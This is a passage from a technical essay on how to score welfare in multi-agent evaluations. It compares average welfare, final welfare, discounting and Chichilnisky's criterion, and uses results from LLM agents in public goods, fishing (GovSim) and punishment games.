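This doesn't work if welfare keeps cycling, because final welfare then depends on where in the cycle the run stops, unless the final window covers whole cycles or is much longer than one cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that some learning rules end in such cycles. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) scores learners by their time-averaged social welfare.

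A flat stretch doesn't prove that welfare has settled either. In the 2017 apple-harvesting study by Perolat and colleagues, an evaluator who looked only at welfare and stopped before about episode 900 would have had no warning of the collapse.

### Three language models in a public goods game

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, published round-by-round payoffs from real agents, which let us check how often the two measures disagree. They tested three LLMs: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the runs discussed here, five copies of the same model played a game for ten rounds, with 20 runs for each model and game. In every round, the agents privately planned a move, publicly announced one and then chose what to do. They also rated how much they trusted one another, and saw their own ratings when planning the next round.

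In the public goods game, one of the six games, each of the five agents starts a round with 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents. A contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that gave it, so the game is a social dilemma. The mean payoff is 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything.

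Welfare is an unusually direct measure of cooperation in this game. If the agents contribute $\bar a$ tokens on average, their mean payoff is $5 - \bar a + 1.5\bar a = 5 + 0.5\bar a$. A mean payoff of 6 therefore corresponds to an average contribution of 2 tokens.

The table below uses the mean payoff per agent, which ranks the models in the same order as the sum because every group has five agents. The running average for each round is the average welfare an evaluator would have calculated by stopping after that round.

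| Round | Claude, latest round | Llama, latest round | Claude, running average | Llama, running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.99 | 5.00 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 5.17 | 5.43 | 5.06 | 5.68 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 5.37 | 5.16 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 5.86 | 5.22 | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| 8 | 5.95 | 5.21 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| 10 | 6.07 | 5.21 | 5.59 | 5.38 |

After all ten rounds, Claude had higher average and final welfare than Llama. Claude's welfare in a single round passed Llama's in round 4, but its running average didn't pass Llama's until round 8. If the experiment had ended after any of rounds 4 to 7, Llama would have ranked higher on average welfare and Claude on final welfare.

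The size of the early lead explains the delay. After three rounds, Llama was 1.87 points per agent ahead of Claude in total, and Claude needed five more rounds to make this up. GPT-5.2 was only 0.83 points ahead of Claude then. Claude first earned more than GPT-5.2 in round 4 and had a slightly higher running average by round 5. Llama earned more than GPT-5.2 in every round, so it would have ranked higher on both measures whichever round the evaluator had stopped at.

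The exact rounds at which Claude overtook Llama are uncertain. Individual payoffs had a standard deviation of about 0.8 for Claude and 0.9 for Llama. If the 100 payoffs per model in each round were independent, the difference between the two models in a single round would have a standard error of about 0.12. Claude's lead in round 4 was only 0.10. The standard error is only approximate, because payoffs within a group aren't independent. The overall pattern is much clearer, because Claude started 0.99 points behind and ended 0.86 ahead.

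### Reversals caused by a noisy last round

Three models and six games give 18 pairs to compare. Over the full ten rounds, average and final welfare rank only two of these pairs in opposite orders, and both reversals look like noise.

The two measures rank GPT and Llama differently in the El Farol Bar game, where each agent chooses whether to go to a bar or stay at home. An agent earns 0 for staying at home. Going earns 10 if fewer than half of the agents go, and −5 otherwise. Llama's agents almost always stayed at home, so their average was 0.01 and their final welfare was 0. GPT's agents often crowded the bar and averaged −0.88, but they happened to earn 0.10 in the last round. GPT therefore ranks higher on final welfare, even though its agents earned −2.70 in the round before.

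The other reversal is between GPT and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In this game, a volunteer earns 0, while an agent that doesn't volunteer earns 1 if someone else does and −5 if nobody does. GPT had the better average, −0.73 compared with −1.39, but Claude was ahead by just 0.08 in the last round.

Measuring final welfare over the last three rounds removes both reversals but creates a new one in a fishing game where GPT and Claude were almost tied. Claude averaged 1.15 and GPT 1.12 over ten rounds, but GPT led 1.22 to 1.17 over the last three. When two methods are this close, a reversal is very weak evidence of how their behaviour changed over time.

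### A truncated game is not a shorter game

Cutting the record after seven rounds shows what an evaluator would have seen at that point, but not how the agents would have played if they had known the game would last seven rounds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, neither agent can lose future cooperation by defecting in that round. If both expect defection there, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

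Some LLMs respond to a known end in this way, but only in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then 0% in round 10. Cutting its record at round 7 would leave out this collapse, but if the game had been set to end at round 7, with the end known in advance, cooperation might well have collapsed in that round.

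What agents are told about a game's length can also change how they play the earlier rounds. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to a public goods game when the instructions gave a probability of continuing instead of a fixed number of rounds. Its contributions did not drop in the last round of the fixed version. Stating the number of rounds lowered them more generally, so excluding the last round would not have removed the effect.

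Shi and colleagues' prompts never state how many rounds there will be. Their first seven rounds are therefore good evidence of how agents play seven rounds without knowing when the game will end, but poor evidence of how they would play if they knew it would end after the seventh. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a similar confusion in its own first version, which compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a known last round, even though the prompts hid the 15-round horizon from the players. *Coopshift* (2026) argues for specifying both what agents are told about future rounds and how data collection actually stops.

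### Reading the two measures together

The two measures together help narrow down what happened in a run, but each combination has several possible causes. For example, high average welfare and low final welfare could result from a late collapse in cooperation, like the one *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found in the final rounds of a ten-round public goods game. The same combination could also occur because the group used up a shared resource or because the run happened to stop on a bad round.

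Low average welfare combined with high final welfare is just as ambiguous. After four to seven rounds, Claude's agents had lower average but higher final welfare than Llama's, and they had reached that result by contributing more. A fishing group could show the same pattern by holding back for most of the run and then catching all the remaining fish.

Evaluators can separate some of these causes with further checks. They can usually detect a lucky or unlucky last round by using a longer final window or more runs, and they can measure the remaining stock to see whether agents achieved a strong finish by using up the resource. Changing what the agents know about the horizon can help evaluators tell whether the agents defected because the end was near. In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to another method or to a benchmark such as the welfare of full cooperation.

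| Average welfare | Final welfare | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agents cooperated throughout; they were skilful or the environment was generous; the run stopped before a decline began |
| High | Low | The agents defected because they knew the end was near; cooperation gradually broke down; they used up a shared resource; some agents dropped out; the run stopped at a low point in a cycle or on an unlucky round |
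| Low | High | The agents learned to cooperate after a poor start; early exploration paid off; they used up a shared resource just before the end; the run stopped at a high point in a cycle or on a lucky round |
| Low | Low | The agents defected throughout; they lacked the skill to do better; the environment offered little; they cooperated only briefly in the middle; the run stopped before slow learners improved |

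## How much the end of a run should count

Average and final welfare are both weighted sums of the welfare trajectory,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t W_t,$$

where the weight $w_t$ sets how much period $t$ counts. Average welfare gives each period a weight of $1/T$. Final welfare gives the last period a weight of 1 and every other period 0, and a final window spreads that weight evenly over the last few periods. Discounting gives the first period a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor below 1 in each later period, so early periods count most. To choose between these measures, an evaluator has to decide what a point is worth at different times.

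Take two groups that play for five periods. Group A earns 6 points in every period, and group B earns 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

| Measure | Weights on periods 1 to 5 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Final welfare | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Final window of two periods | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 24.57 | 21.99 |

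B is 6 points behind in the first period and 3 behind in the second, and it leads by the same amounts in the fifth and fourth. Its weighted lead over the whole run is therefore

$$6(w_5 - w_1) + 3(w_4 - w_2).$$

A and B score the same if every period has equal weight. A scores higher if the weights fall from each period to the next, so no discount factor below 1 can put B ahead. B scores higher if the weights rise from each period to the next.

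### Matching the weights to the purpose

Average welfare is useful because losses during a run are real losses to someone. If the agents schedule deliveries for paying customers and each period is a week, B's customers got nothing of value in the first week. Average welfare counts that week in full, so it suits a live service.

A prototype that a company trains in simulation is different, because nobody was waiting for the simulated deliveries. The company wants to know how well the agents will do once they start work, and final welfare is the better guide to that. When the test and the later use both matter, the evaluator can add them up. If the test lasts $T$ periods and the group then works for another $M$ periods at the level it had reached, its total is

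$$T \times \text{average welfare} + M \times \text{final welfare}.$$

If a method averages 2 points less welfare per period than its rival over a 50-period test but ends 1 point ahead, it needs 100 more periods to make up the difference. This calculation assumes that the 1-point lead continues, so it would be wrong if the lead came from luck or if a resource ran out.

The case for keeping both measures is clearest for permanent institutions, such as rules by which agents share a reservoir's water among several towns. The rules have no planned end, so the level of welfare they eventually produce matters a great deal. But people also live in those towns during the first years, and a designer who looked only at final welfare could impose any hardship on them. Reporting both measures shows the trade-off. Combining them into one score requires a weight for the long run, and economists have argued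 for about a century about how to treat the future.

### Ramsey's objection to discounting

In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed the habit to weak imagination, though he still included a discount rate in some of his calculations. By his standard, A's higher discounted score is no reason to prefer A, because B's later points are worth as much as A's earlier ones.

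Ramsey objected to discounting enjoyments merely because they come later. An evaluator may instead discount later periods because they might never happen. If there is a 10% chance after each period that the operator shuts the group down, the probability that the fifth period takes place is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. B's 12 points in that period then have an expected value of 7.87, and the expected total over the five periods is exactly the discounted sum in the table. This reasoning justifies discounting when planning a run, but not when evaluating a completed one, because by then all five periods have happened.

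Ramsey's position is harder to apply to an endless future. The total welfare of infinitely many generations can be infinite, and if $N$ generations each get a weight of $1/N$, every weight shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Ramsey dealt with this by ranking paths by their total shortfall from the best attainable level of welfare. That shortfall can also be infinite, and then the method can't rank the paths.

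### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, looked for a way to rank endless streams of welfare that neglects neither end. Each stream has one value per generation, on a scale from 0 to 1. She required the ranking to cover every pair of streams and to favour a stream whenever one generation gains and none loses. She then added two axioms:

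- **No dictatorship of the present.** A ranking violates this axiom if, whenever it puts one stream above another, there is a generation after which nothing that happens could reverse the order.
- **No dictatorship of the future.** A ranking violates this axiom if, whenever it puts one stream above another, no change to any finite number of early generations could reverse the order.

Discounting violates the first axiom. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all generations add up to 10, but those after the hundredth add up to only about 0.0003. If one stream leads by more than that after 100 generations, nothing later can change the ranking. A smaller lead or a factor closer to 1 only makes the cut-off later. The long-run average violates the second axiom, because it stays the same whatever happens to the first million generations.

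Chichilnisky's solution is to add a criterion of each kind:

$$W(\alpha) = \sum_{g=1}^{\infty} \lambda_g \alpha_g + \phi(\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the welfare of generation $g$, and the weights $\lambda_g$ are positive and have a finite sum. The term $\phi$ depends only on the long run. If welfare settles at some level, $\phi$ is a constant times that level. The sum gives every generation some weight, and $\phi$ keeps the weight on the distant future from shrinking to zero. Chichilnisky also proved that every continuous ranking that satisfies her conditions has this form, if the rate at which it trades one generation's welfare for another's doesn't depend on how well off they are.

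A test of AI agents is finite, so the axioms don't strictly apply to it. *Sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 2010) describes a finite counterpart, in which the weights decline over time but the last generation gets extra weight. For the two groups above, we can add $\theta$ times final welfare to the discounted sum. A then scores $24.57 + 6\theta$ and B scores $21.99 + 12\theta$, so B ranks higher once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.43.

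The axioms require the long run to have some weight, but they don't fix the amount, so they don't determine whether $\theta$ should be above or below 0.43. The discount weights need only be positive with a finite sum. In one resource problem that Chichilnisky mentions, people value the stock they leave as well as what they consume, and the weight of the long run affects how much they leave.

The long-run term is also ambiguous for streams that never settle. If welfare alternates between 0 and 1 forever, a long-run term that meets her conditions can value the stream at 0, at 1 or anywhere in between. She wrote that the axioms are "by no means unique". For an evaluator, the criterion is a good argument against ignoring either the beginning or the end of a run, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

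### Principals with different discount rates

The people an AI system serves may disagree about how much the future matters. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that acts for several principals, each with their own discount factor, and tries to maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs.

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Bob is much less patient. The table shows their payoffs under the paper's formula, in millions of dollars.

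| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to expand, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. No single discount factor leads to that plan, because expanding immediately is better with any factor above 4/7 and never expanding is better with any factor below it. An evaluator who compromised on 1/2 would recommend never expanding, which by the owners' own discount factors is worth $0.61 million less to them than waiting two years.

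The two-year wait is best because the owners' combined weights don't shrink at a constant rate. The second year counts half as much as the first, but later each year counts almost two thirds as much as the one before. Bob's weights shrink faster than Alice's, so the combined weights increasingly reflect hers. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, in general, the best strategy eventually follows the most patient principal. To carry out that strategy, the agent may need to count the steps it has taken. An agent that restarted its calculation every year would always find it best to wait another two years, so it would never expand.

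Adding a long-run term of Chichilnisky's kind can cause a similar problem. Suppose Bob decided alone and also gave some weight to the income the hotel eventually settles at. His long-run income would be the same whichever year he expanded, and each year of delay would raise his discounted sum, so he would always do better to wait another year. But if he never expanded, he would lose the long-run gain, so he would have no best plan. Chichilnisky reports a related result for a renewable resource, where an optimal plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time.

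Adding up discounted payoffs also gives patient people more influence. Alice's weights over all years add up to 3 and Bob's to 1.5. If we rescale the weights so that both owners have the same total, the best wait becomes three years instead of two. The hotel is an invented case, and the researchers' experiments measured how fast their algorithm solves randomly generated problems, so neither is evidence of how much real principals discount.

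### Worst periods and rolling windows

The worst-period and rolling-window scores from *Welfarist Control Design*, a paper on automated systems that share out resources such as electricity and bus services, don't use fixed weights. Scoring by the worst period gives A 6 points and B 0. This method suits a service where a single bad period does lasting harm. But worst-period scores are only comparable between runs of the same length, because longer runs have more chances to contain a bad period. If A's welfare varied randomly around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, its expected worst period would be about 4.8 in a run of five periods and 3.5 in a run of 100.

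Another option in the paper is to multiply together the welfare from each period, which makes sense if a point in one period can't be compared with a point in another. B would again score 0 because of its first period, at least if the evaluator measures welfare from zero.

The argument for a rolling window is that a society may not want the way it shared a resource ten years ago to affect its decisions today. With a window of the latest three periods, A's average is always 6, while B's goes from 3 to 6 to 9. By period 4, the window no longer includes B's first period, so that period no longer counts against whoever was responsible for it.

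An evaluator can also discount the past gradually, giving the latest period a weight of 1 and each earlier period 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. B then scores 27.15 and A 24.57. The same factor favoured A when the earliest period had the most weight, so an evaluator who reports "discounted welfare" should say which end of the run counts most.

The same work on control also shows how a system can have good welfare at the end, or in its plans, without treating people well along the way. One of its methods adjusts decisions step by step in response to measured outcomes. The method's guarantee covers only the steady state that the system approaches, so, like final welfare, it leaves out what happens before then. If conditions keep changing, the system has to keep readjusting, and nobody compensates the people who lose out each time.

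Another method plans several steps ahead and can make up for an early loss with a later gain. In a simulated electricity grid, one such plan gave a household no grid energy in the first few steps and compensated it afterwards. But such a controller carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, which can postpone the compensation again. The household might never get any grid energy, even though every plan looks fair over its full length. An evaluator can detect this only by scoring what the household actually received.

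## Repeated games and shared resources

Welfare can rise or fall from round to round even when the same agents play throughout a run, because the agents react to one another and may use up or build up a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. They may also change their behaviour because they know the game is about to end. All of this affects final welfare more than average welfare, sometimes misleadingly.

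### Four measures for a shared resource

The four measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed for their apple-harvesting game summarise what happens within an episode. Suppose there are $N$ agents and $T$ time steps, and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward. Efficiency is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}{T}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes. The order of adding makes no difference to a sum, so for a single episode

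$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t.$$

Efficiency is therefore average welfare with the time step as the period. (The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps.)

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{N\sum_{k}R_k}.$$

The sum in the numerator counts each pair of agents once. $E$ is 1 if all agents earn the same and $1/N$ if one agent earns everything. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces the $N$ in the denominator with $N-1$, which lowers the minimum to 0. For two agents, one of which earns everything, $E$ is 0.5 under the 2017 formula and 0 under the 2022 formula.

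Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{i,t}\right],$$

where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if another agent's beam has put agent $i$ out of play at step $t$, and 0 otherwise.

Sustainability is the average time at which the agents collect rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right], \qquad t_i = \mathbb{E}[\,t \mid r_{i,t} > 0\,].$$

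The formula for $t_i$ averages the steps at which agent $i$ earned any reward, regardless of its size. An agent that earns 10 points in period 1 and 1 point in period 5 has a $t_i$ of 3, and so does an agent that earns 1 point in period 1 and 10 in period 5. This makes little difference in the apple game, where each apple is worth one point, but it matters in games where agents choose how much to take.

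High sustainability doesn't imply high welfare either. If each agent collected only one apple, on the last step of a 1,000-step episode, sustainability would be 1,000, the highest possible value. A group that collected apples at every step would score about 500.

Sustainability is most useful when reported with efficiency. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, reported it alongside collective return. They define an intertemporal social dilemma as a situation in which defecting gives an agent the highest return over any sufficiently short period ahead but leads to poor results for the group later. Commons Harvest, which they call Harvest, is one example.

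Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Harvest, then plotted the group's rewards over an episode. The comparison agents' rewards dwindled, and hardly any apples were left at the end. Agents trained to value each other's rewards and an even split earned rewards at a nearly constant rate. Their efficiency was 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the others. The purely self-interested pair had the highest equality, 0.99, because both agents took similar shares of a shrinking supply. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact differences are uncertain.

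In that experiment, the agents ran out of apples before the episode ended, so final welfare would have been low and correctly reflected the overharvesting. If agents overharvest only at the last moment, final welfare is high and hides the problem.

### Emptying the lake in the last month

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a test for groups of LLMs. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and can talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months.

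A group can catch 50 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. Suppose one group does this for all twelve months, a second does it for eleven months and takes all 100 tons in the twelfth, and a third empties the lake in the first month.

| | Steady | Empties lake in month 12 | Empties lake in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catch (tons) | 600 | 650 | 100 |
| Average welfare | 50 | 54.2 | 8.3 |
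| Final welfare | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Sustainability, 2017 formula (months) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Fish left after the last catch (tons) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The group that empties the lake in month 12 beats the steady group on both average and final welfare. Sustainability doesn't distinguish the groups, because the agents in both catch something every month. Weighting each month by its catch would make the problem worse, since it would raise sustainability to 6.9 for the group that emptied the lake. Only the last row of the table shows the damage, so an evaluator should report the remaining stock next to any welfare figure from a shared resource.

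Emptying the lake at the end isn't a failure of cooperation among the five agents. The lake can grow by at most 50 tons between months, and a twelve-month run has eleven such intervals, so no group can catch more than $100 + 11 \times 50 = 650$ tons. If fish have no value after month 12, the best possible plan ends by emptying the lake, which harms only those who would have fished there afterwards.

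An evaluator who cares about those later users can also count the fish left in the lake. If a ton left counts as much as a ton caught, the steady group scores 650 tons, with 600 caught and 50 left, the same as the other group. If a ton left counts for more, the steady group scores higher. The extra weight is easy to justify if fishing will continue, because after one more month the steady group would also have caught 650 tons and would still have 50 tons in the lake.

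The same problem can arise in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Hughes and colleagues also used. The clean water is a stock that agents maintain by spending time away from the apples. Agents that stop cleaning shortly before the end can still pick apples that grow because of their earlier work, but they leave the waste for the next users. Measuring the waste at the end would detect this, just as counting the remaining fish does in GovSim.

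### What GovSim measures

Piatti and colleagues followed the 2017 study in reporting several measures. Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve. Total gain is the amount each agent collects over the run, and equality uses the Gini coefficient as before. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with a benchmark of 600 tons:

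$$u = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; 600 - \text{total catch})}{600}.$$

The formula caps efficiency at 1, so the steady group and the group that empties the lake in month 12 both get a perfect score. They probably tie on survival time as well. Models that took everything in the first month got a survival time of 1, so the month of the collapse counted as survived, and the group that collapses in month 12 would get 12.

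GovSim also measures over-usage, the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainable limit. As written, the formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. Five agents that each took 20 tons in the last month would all stay below it. If the limit were 10 tons per agent, those five catches out of the group's 60, or about 8%, would count as over-usage.

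Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishing scenario and in two others with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about river pollution. Each model played every scenario five times. The table shows the averages for six of the models.

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Total gain per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% |
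| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% |

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are a historical baseline and only weak evidence of what current systems would do. The scores still show what the measures can detect. For example, a gain of 20 per agent with a survival time of one month means that Llama-3-70B's groups took all 100 units immediately.

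Claude 3 Opus survived more often than GPT-4-turbo but collected less. This is close to a case where final and average welfare rank the two models differently, because a group that has not survived earns nothing in the last month. The evidence is thin, though, because the survival rates differ by only one run out of 15 and the 95% confidence intervals for total gain extend about 22 units in each direction.

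GPT-4o's results show a different kind of waste, because some surviving groups must have taken less than they safely could. Eight of its 15 runs survived. If all eight had reached full efficiency, the average over the 15 runs would have been at least 60%, since even a collapsed run yields about 16%. The actual average was 55%. Piatti and colleagues noticed similar caution in the conversations, where GPT-4-turbo in particular tended to argue for limits below the sustainable one. A healthy stock at the end may therefore mean that the agents managed the lake well or that they fished too cautiously.

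When Piatti and colleagues told agents in GovSim that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, average survival time rose by four months and total gain by 29 units. This suggests that many of the collapses happened because agents failed to foresee the consequences, not because they were willing to exploit the others, so low welfare in GovSim is only partly a measure of uncooperativeness.

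### Defection near a known end

In games without a shared stock, agents can still lower final welfare by defecting in a round they know is the last. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, in which mutual cooperation earns the pair 4 points a round and mutual defection earns 2. If they cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, their average welfare is 3.8 and their final welfare is 2. A pair in which one agent exploits the other throughout earns 3 points every round, so it ranks lower than the first pair on average welfare but higher on final welfare.

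Lengthening the game reduces the effect of last-round defection on average welfare but not on final welfare. Over 100 rounds, the pair's average rises to 3.98, while its final welfare is still 2. Averaging final welfare over the last five rounds helps only partly. It raises final welfare to 3.6, but the single round of defection still lowers the result by a fifth of the gap between full cooperation and full defection.

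In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, groups of three LLM agents played a public goods game that they were told would last ten rounds. In each round, an agent either kept its 10 points or contributed them to a pool, which the game multiplied by a factor $r$ and shared equally. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and collapsed in the final rounds. The agents increasingly chose the same action as one another rather than acting at random, and by the final rounds that action was mostly to keep their points.

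How much this collapse reduces welfare depends heavily on $r$. If $k$ agents contribute, the group gains $10k(r-1)$ points in that round. Full cooperation adds 57 points when $r$ is 2.9 but only 3 points when $r$ is 1.1. Even if the agents stopped cooperating at the same rate in both versions, final welfare could therefore fall sharply when $r$ is 2.9 and barely change when $r$ is 1.1.

The ten-round study can't show how much of the decline came from agents knowing when the game would end, because cooperation also fell in earlier rounds and no group played with an unknown end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that when people play public goods games, cooperation typically starts fairly high and declines with repetition. An agent may stop contributing because others have taken advantage of it, whatever it believes about the number of rounds left.

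One remedy is to make the end uncertain. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another round, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout gives an agent an expected total of $2/(1-\delta)$ points. Defecting now gives it 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

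$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 1/2$ the game lasts only two rounds on average, so even a short game can support cooperation if the agents don't know which round is the last. This result describes what rational agents could sustain, and LLMs may not reason this way. An uncertain end also makes run lengths vary. An evaluator comparing two methods should draw the lengths in advance and use the same ones for both, or random differences in length will add noise to the comparison.

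The other remedy is to keep the known final round but exclude it from final welfare. This works well when the drop is sudden. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then never in round 10, so a window covering rounds 7 to 9 would reflect its usual behaviour much better than round 10 alone. The remedy works badly when the decline begins earlier, as in the three-agent game, because the remaining rounds include much of it. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data would also let an evaluator remove whichever rounds look bad.

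I would still report the excluded round separately. Some real tasks have a known end, such as a contract that expires on a fixed date, and an agent that stops cooperating on the last day can do significant damage.

### Punishment costs early and pays later

When agents can punish free-riders, the effect on welfare can depend on the length of the game. Punishment immediately lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and its target. The benefit comes later, if the group contributes more and rarely needs to punish anyone.

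Suppose a group without punishment earns 12 points per period. A group with punishment earns 8 points in each of the first ten periods, while it is still punishing free-riders, and 14 from then on. In a ten-period game, punishment lowers average welfare from 12 to 8. In a 50-period game, punishment raises the average to 12.8. The two groups' averages are equal after 30 periods, but final welfare is higher with punishment from period 11. An experimenter who tested only the short game would conclude that punishment was harmful.

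Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) by comparing human groups in games of 10 and 50 periods. Punishment clearly benefited the groups in the longer games. Later evidence supports the view that game length matters, but adds a condition.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader experiment with 7,100 people. The experiment varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of rounds (1 to 30), the size of the group (2 to 20) and whether players knew when the game would end. The 360 experimental conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish one another. Different groups played games of different lengths, so the study compares short games with long ones rather than early and late parts of the same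 game.

In the first wave of the experiment, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could have given. But it lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the welfare of a group that contributes nothing and 1 is that of a group that contributes everything. In the second wave, which repeated each condition 8 to 12 times, welfare was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the conditions, the effect of punishment on welfare ranged from a 44% reduction to a 43% improvement.

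Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate. The benefit of length was smaller when players could also see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that can talk may agree on what they expect from members and then need to punish less often, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Communication was also a much better predictor than game length. Shuffling the communication data increased their best model's prediction error by 60%, compared with 11.5% for game length.

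I think this changes how to read the older comparison of short and long games. A longer game gives punishment more time to raise welfare, but groups that can't coordinate may lose welfare to it for longer. So even if early losses explain why average welfare is low, an evaluator shouldn't assume that punishment would raise final welfare. The 2025 study also gives little reason to trust expert intuition here, since none of the 553 people who forecast its results, including 53 academics, beat the best statistical model.

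### Rewards, punishment and a mismatched table

LLM agents don't necessarily use sanctions as people do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them within the group. The agents also had separate tokens for sanctions. Each one cost the agent using it 1, and either gave the recipient 1 as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

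The researchers compared the models with people in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The table below shows some of their results.

| | Mean contribution | Mean payoff per round | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave at least 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | not given | 92.9% (final periods) | 86.1% (final periods) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 83.4% |
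| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 53.0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 24.0% |

Two of the human values cover only the final periods, according to a footnote to the original table, while the models' values cover the whole game. People in the 2006 experiment often preferred the group without sanctions at first and moved to the group with sanctions over time, so their share in the latter over the whole game would have been lower than 92.9%. GPT-4o-mini appears to have slightly fewer high contributors than the human groups (83.4% compared with 86.1%), but the order might change if both figures covered the same periods. The comparison is more reliable for Llama, because its 99.6% is higher than the human figure even though the human figure comes from the most favourable part of the game.

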